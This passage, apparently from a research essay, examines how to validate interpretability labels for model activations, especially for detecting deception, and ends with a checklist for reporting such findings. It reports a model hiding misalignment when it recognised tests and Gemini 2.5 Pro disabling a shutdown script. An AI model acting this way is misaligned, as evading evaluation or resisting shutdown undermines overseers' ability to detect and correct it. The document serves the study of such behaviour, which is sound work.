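In detection scoring, a judge model reads a description of a unit and a mix of passages, then predicts which passages activate the unit. Paulo and Belrose used 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages for each feature. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the features scored below 0.62. Using the better neuron descriptions from Tigges and colleagues, a judge told activating passages from random text with 95% accuracy.

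Even 95% can be misleading because most units are rarely active, so false alarms outnumber real cases, as they do with rare deception. If a unit is active in one passage in 100, and a judge recognises 95% of those passages but wrongly accepts 5% of the others, only 16% of the passages it accepts would activate the unit.

A wrong label can also pass easily when the comparison is random text. If a feature responds to crime fiction but is labeled "deception", the label would probably still distinguish its activating passages from recipes and football reports quite well. To expose the mistake, researchers would have to include honest discussions of fraud, lies without any criminal setting, and crime stories in which nobody lies.

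Simulation is a harder test. The judge predicts how strongly a neuron activates at each token, and researchers put these predictions into the model in place of the real values. The score is

recovered share = (damage repaired by predicted values) / (most damage that could be repaired)

where the damage is the harm to the model's predictions from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues recovered 73% in the range where neurons are highly active. They also used the descriptions to write new passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. That is good evidence that a description captures more than a few memorable examples, although it doesn't rule out other causes of activation.

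A label can also score highly despite omissions. The existing automatic description of the "John" neuron described when it activates but did not mention John. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which explanations of neurons changed depending on which texts were used, so a neuron labelled from web pages may need a different label for agents' logs.

Labels contain some information about reliability. In the GPT-2 study, 4.5 times as many stable features as unstable ones had perfect detection scores. GPT-5 could tell with 88% accuracy whether a feature was stable from its explanation alone. Researchers might use labels to decide which features to check first, but a model could hardly certify a deception feature by reading its label.

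### Plausible labels for random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many brain regions without correcting for chance, so some seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) describes the same risk in research on neural networks. Probes, SAEs and even some causal tests can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

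Suppose researchers search a dictionary of 16,384 features for ones that are more active in deceptive transcripts, and a feature unrelated to deception has a 1% chance of passing their test. Even if every feature were unrelated to deception, about 164 would pass. Someone who then read the texts that most activate those features might well find a story to fit several of them.

Meloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, stating its uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives. To test a feature labeled "secrecy", researchers could run the same search on a model with random weights, or on transcripts with shuffled labels, and count how many equally good features they find. They could also test whether "formal writing" or "security code" predicts the activations as well as "secrecy" does.

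Researchers have not agreed on how much evidence they need to label an activation. A label could rest on top-activating texts, a detection score, a steering experiment or all three, and each supports a different claim. For example, a steering experiment can show that a direction can influence behaviour, but not how often the direction is active when the behaviour occurs. Researchers also lack reliable ground truth for intent.

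### Moving a label to another model

Even a well-tested label applies only to the model, layer and version in which researchers tested it. Two networks can learn the same structure but place it along different directions. Henry (*The Weights Already Know*, 2026) trained small networks on the same classification task from different seeds and found that their activation directions overlapped no more than expected by chance. After Henry rotated one network's activation space to fit the other's, the overlap in early layers rose to 0.99.

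For example, one model might represent concealment along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1). The dot product of these directions is zero, so a detector built for the first model would miss concealment in the second. A 90-degree rotation would align the two directions, but researchers need activations from both models on the same inputs to find it. Language models are also much more complicated than Henry's classifiers, and models of different sizes often have activations with different numbers of dimensions, which no rotation can match.

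Labels may transfer better within one model. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and that fine-tuning, a further round of training, reuses functions that neurons had already learned. Comparing each neuron before and after fine-tuning also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. But the effects of features can shift during training, as they did in Claude Mythos Preview, so developers would have to repeat at least the most important tests on each new version, including the one they release.

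Outsiders can't do any of this for a model with closed weights. When Anthropic reports that a "strategic manipulation" feature was active, readers can't train another SAE to see whether the feature reappears, search for texts that contradict the label, or measure how often the feature is active in honest work. They also can't tell whether Goodfire's results hold for the leading closed models. By contrast, inneratom-ai published measurements on 23 open models 18 days after the paper by Tigges and colleagues, and could show how a choice of counting rule had affected its main figure.

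### Benchmarks and official standards

SAEBench is the closest thing to a common test for dictionaries. It scores an SAE on eight measures, including absorption and the quality of automatic labels. Gerasimov and colleagues used it to confirm that their pooled dictionary was competitive with a standard one. But SAEBench compares whole dictionaries, and one with a good average could still have a misleading deception feature. It also doesn't measure whether features reappear when an SAE is trained with another seed.

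AxBench compares methods for detecting and steering concepts in two small Gemma 2 models. Prompting steered best, and a difference in means detected concepts best, ahead of SAEs. These results help in choosing a tool, but the concepts appear in the text, so a high score is not evidence that a method can find something a model doesn't write down.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests whether methods can find the parts of a model that perform a task, or the directions that represent a known step in it, such as carrying a digit in addition. SAE features matched such steps no better than the individual numbers in an activation did. The benchmark has clear right answers because researchers know what steps the task requires, but nobody has a comparable list of steps for deception.

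Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and related data, and it supports probes, features and custom vectors. It makes labels much easier to inspect and compare, but a label's presence there doesn't mean that the label has passed any particular test.

No official standard covers how to assign meanings to activations. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists being "explainable and interpretable" as a characteristic of trustworthy AI. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how organisations manage AI, and the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes approaches to explainability. The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI includes measures for developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and gives transparency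 into chains of thought as an example of an emerging safeguard. None of these documents requires developers to assign meanings to activations or specifies what evidence would support them.

### Whether researchers want a standard now

Google DeepMind's interpretability team doubts that finding a correct set of units is the right goal for now. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published in December 2025, argues that researchers should judge methods by proxy tasks, measurable tasks that stand in for a real safety goal. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, partly on making them reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features. It later realised that it didn't know how accurate a reconstruction had to be for any practical purpose, and that it had learned far more by testing SAEs on tasks.

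The team's main example comes from Anthropic, whose existing tests had found no misalignment in Claude Sonnet 4.5, apparently because the model recognised them as tests. When Anthropic subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Anthropic obtained this safety-relevant result without a complete theory of how the model represents being tested.

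But the 8% figure shows what the model would do outside a test only if subtracting the direction removes awareness of the test and little else. If the direction also represents caution or a sense of being watched by users, subtracting it could cause some of the misconduct that the researchers counted.

The DeepMind team also recommends trying the simplest method first. It investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The chain of thought suggested that conflicting instructions had confused the model. When the researchers clarified that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to label any activations. The team acknowledges that a proxy can mislead, as when a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions does well on a benchmark but misses strategic deception.

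*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that optimising a metric displaces efforts to understand the model. The post uses natural language autoencoders as an example of a method that fails by both standards, because researchers can't trace which part of an activation led to an explanation and the verbalizer may invent the reasoning they want to monitor. This criticism understates the method's usefulness, since it has helped auditors find hidden goals, but it is a fair warning about using the explanations as evidence of intent. A commenter on the DeepMind post objected more broadly that important scientific discoveries often come from curiosity and that nobody can plan for them.

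Task performance works best as a test when researchers can check the answer. A developer can find out whether a probe catches cheating without knowing exactly what its direction represents. But if the developer reports that a model was hiding something, the claim depends on what the activations mean, which a benchmark score for cheating can't establish. Shared definitions would also help outsiders compare companies. At present, what one developer calls "strategic manipulation" might be what another calls "deception", or it might include persuasion that nobody would consider dishonest.

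Requiring every team to use the same unit would still be premature. Anthropic moved from feature labels towards sentences within a few months in 2026, and neurons became serious candidates again that autumn. Cammarata, who makes the strongest case for neurons, is wary of applying one standard measure even to all neurons. Teams would find it easier to agree on reporting, because each can disclose how it assigned a meaning without persuading the others to use the same method.

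### What a usable report of a mismatch would state

1. The model, its version, the layer and the tokens that the researchers examined, and whether the activations came from the model that wrote the text.
2. The unit and how the researchers obtained it, with the training data for a probe, or the dictionary size and the reappearance rate for an SAE feature.
3. The label, who or what wrote it, and its score on texts that include close but negative cases.
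4. The cutoff, and how often harmless transcripts of the same kind exceed it.
5. How many units and transcripts the researchers searched, and how they chose the cases they published.
6. The readings from every tool they applied to the episode, including tools that found nothing.
7. The chain of thought, output and instructions at the same point, and what a text monitor flagged when it had access to all of them.
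8. The innocent explanations they considered, and the changes to the prompt or activations that they used to test each one.
9. Which conduct they confirmed from the transcript or the agent's actions, and which beliefs or intentions they inferred from activations.
10. What outsiders can check for themselves, and who has repeated the analysis.
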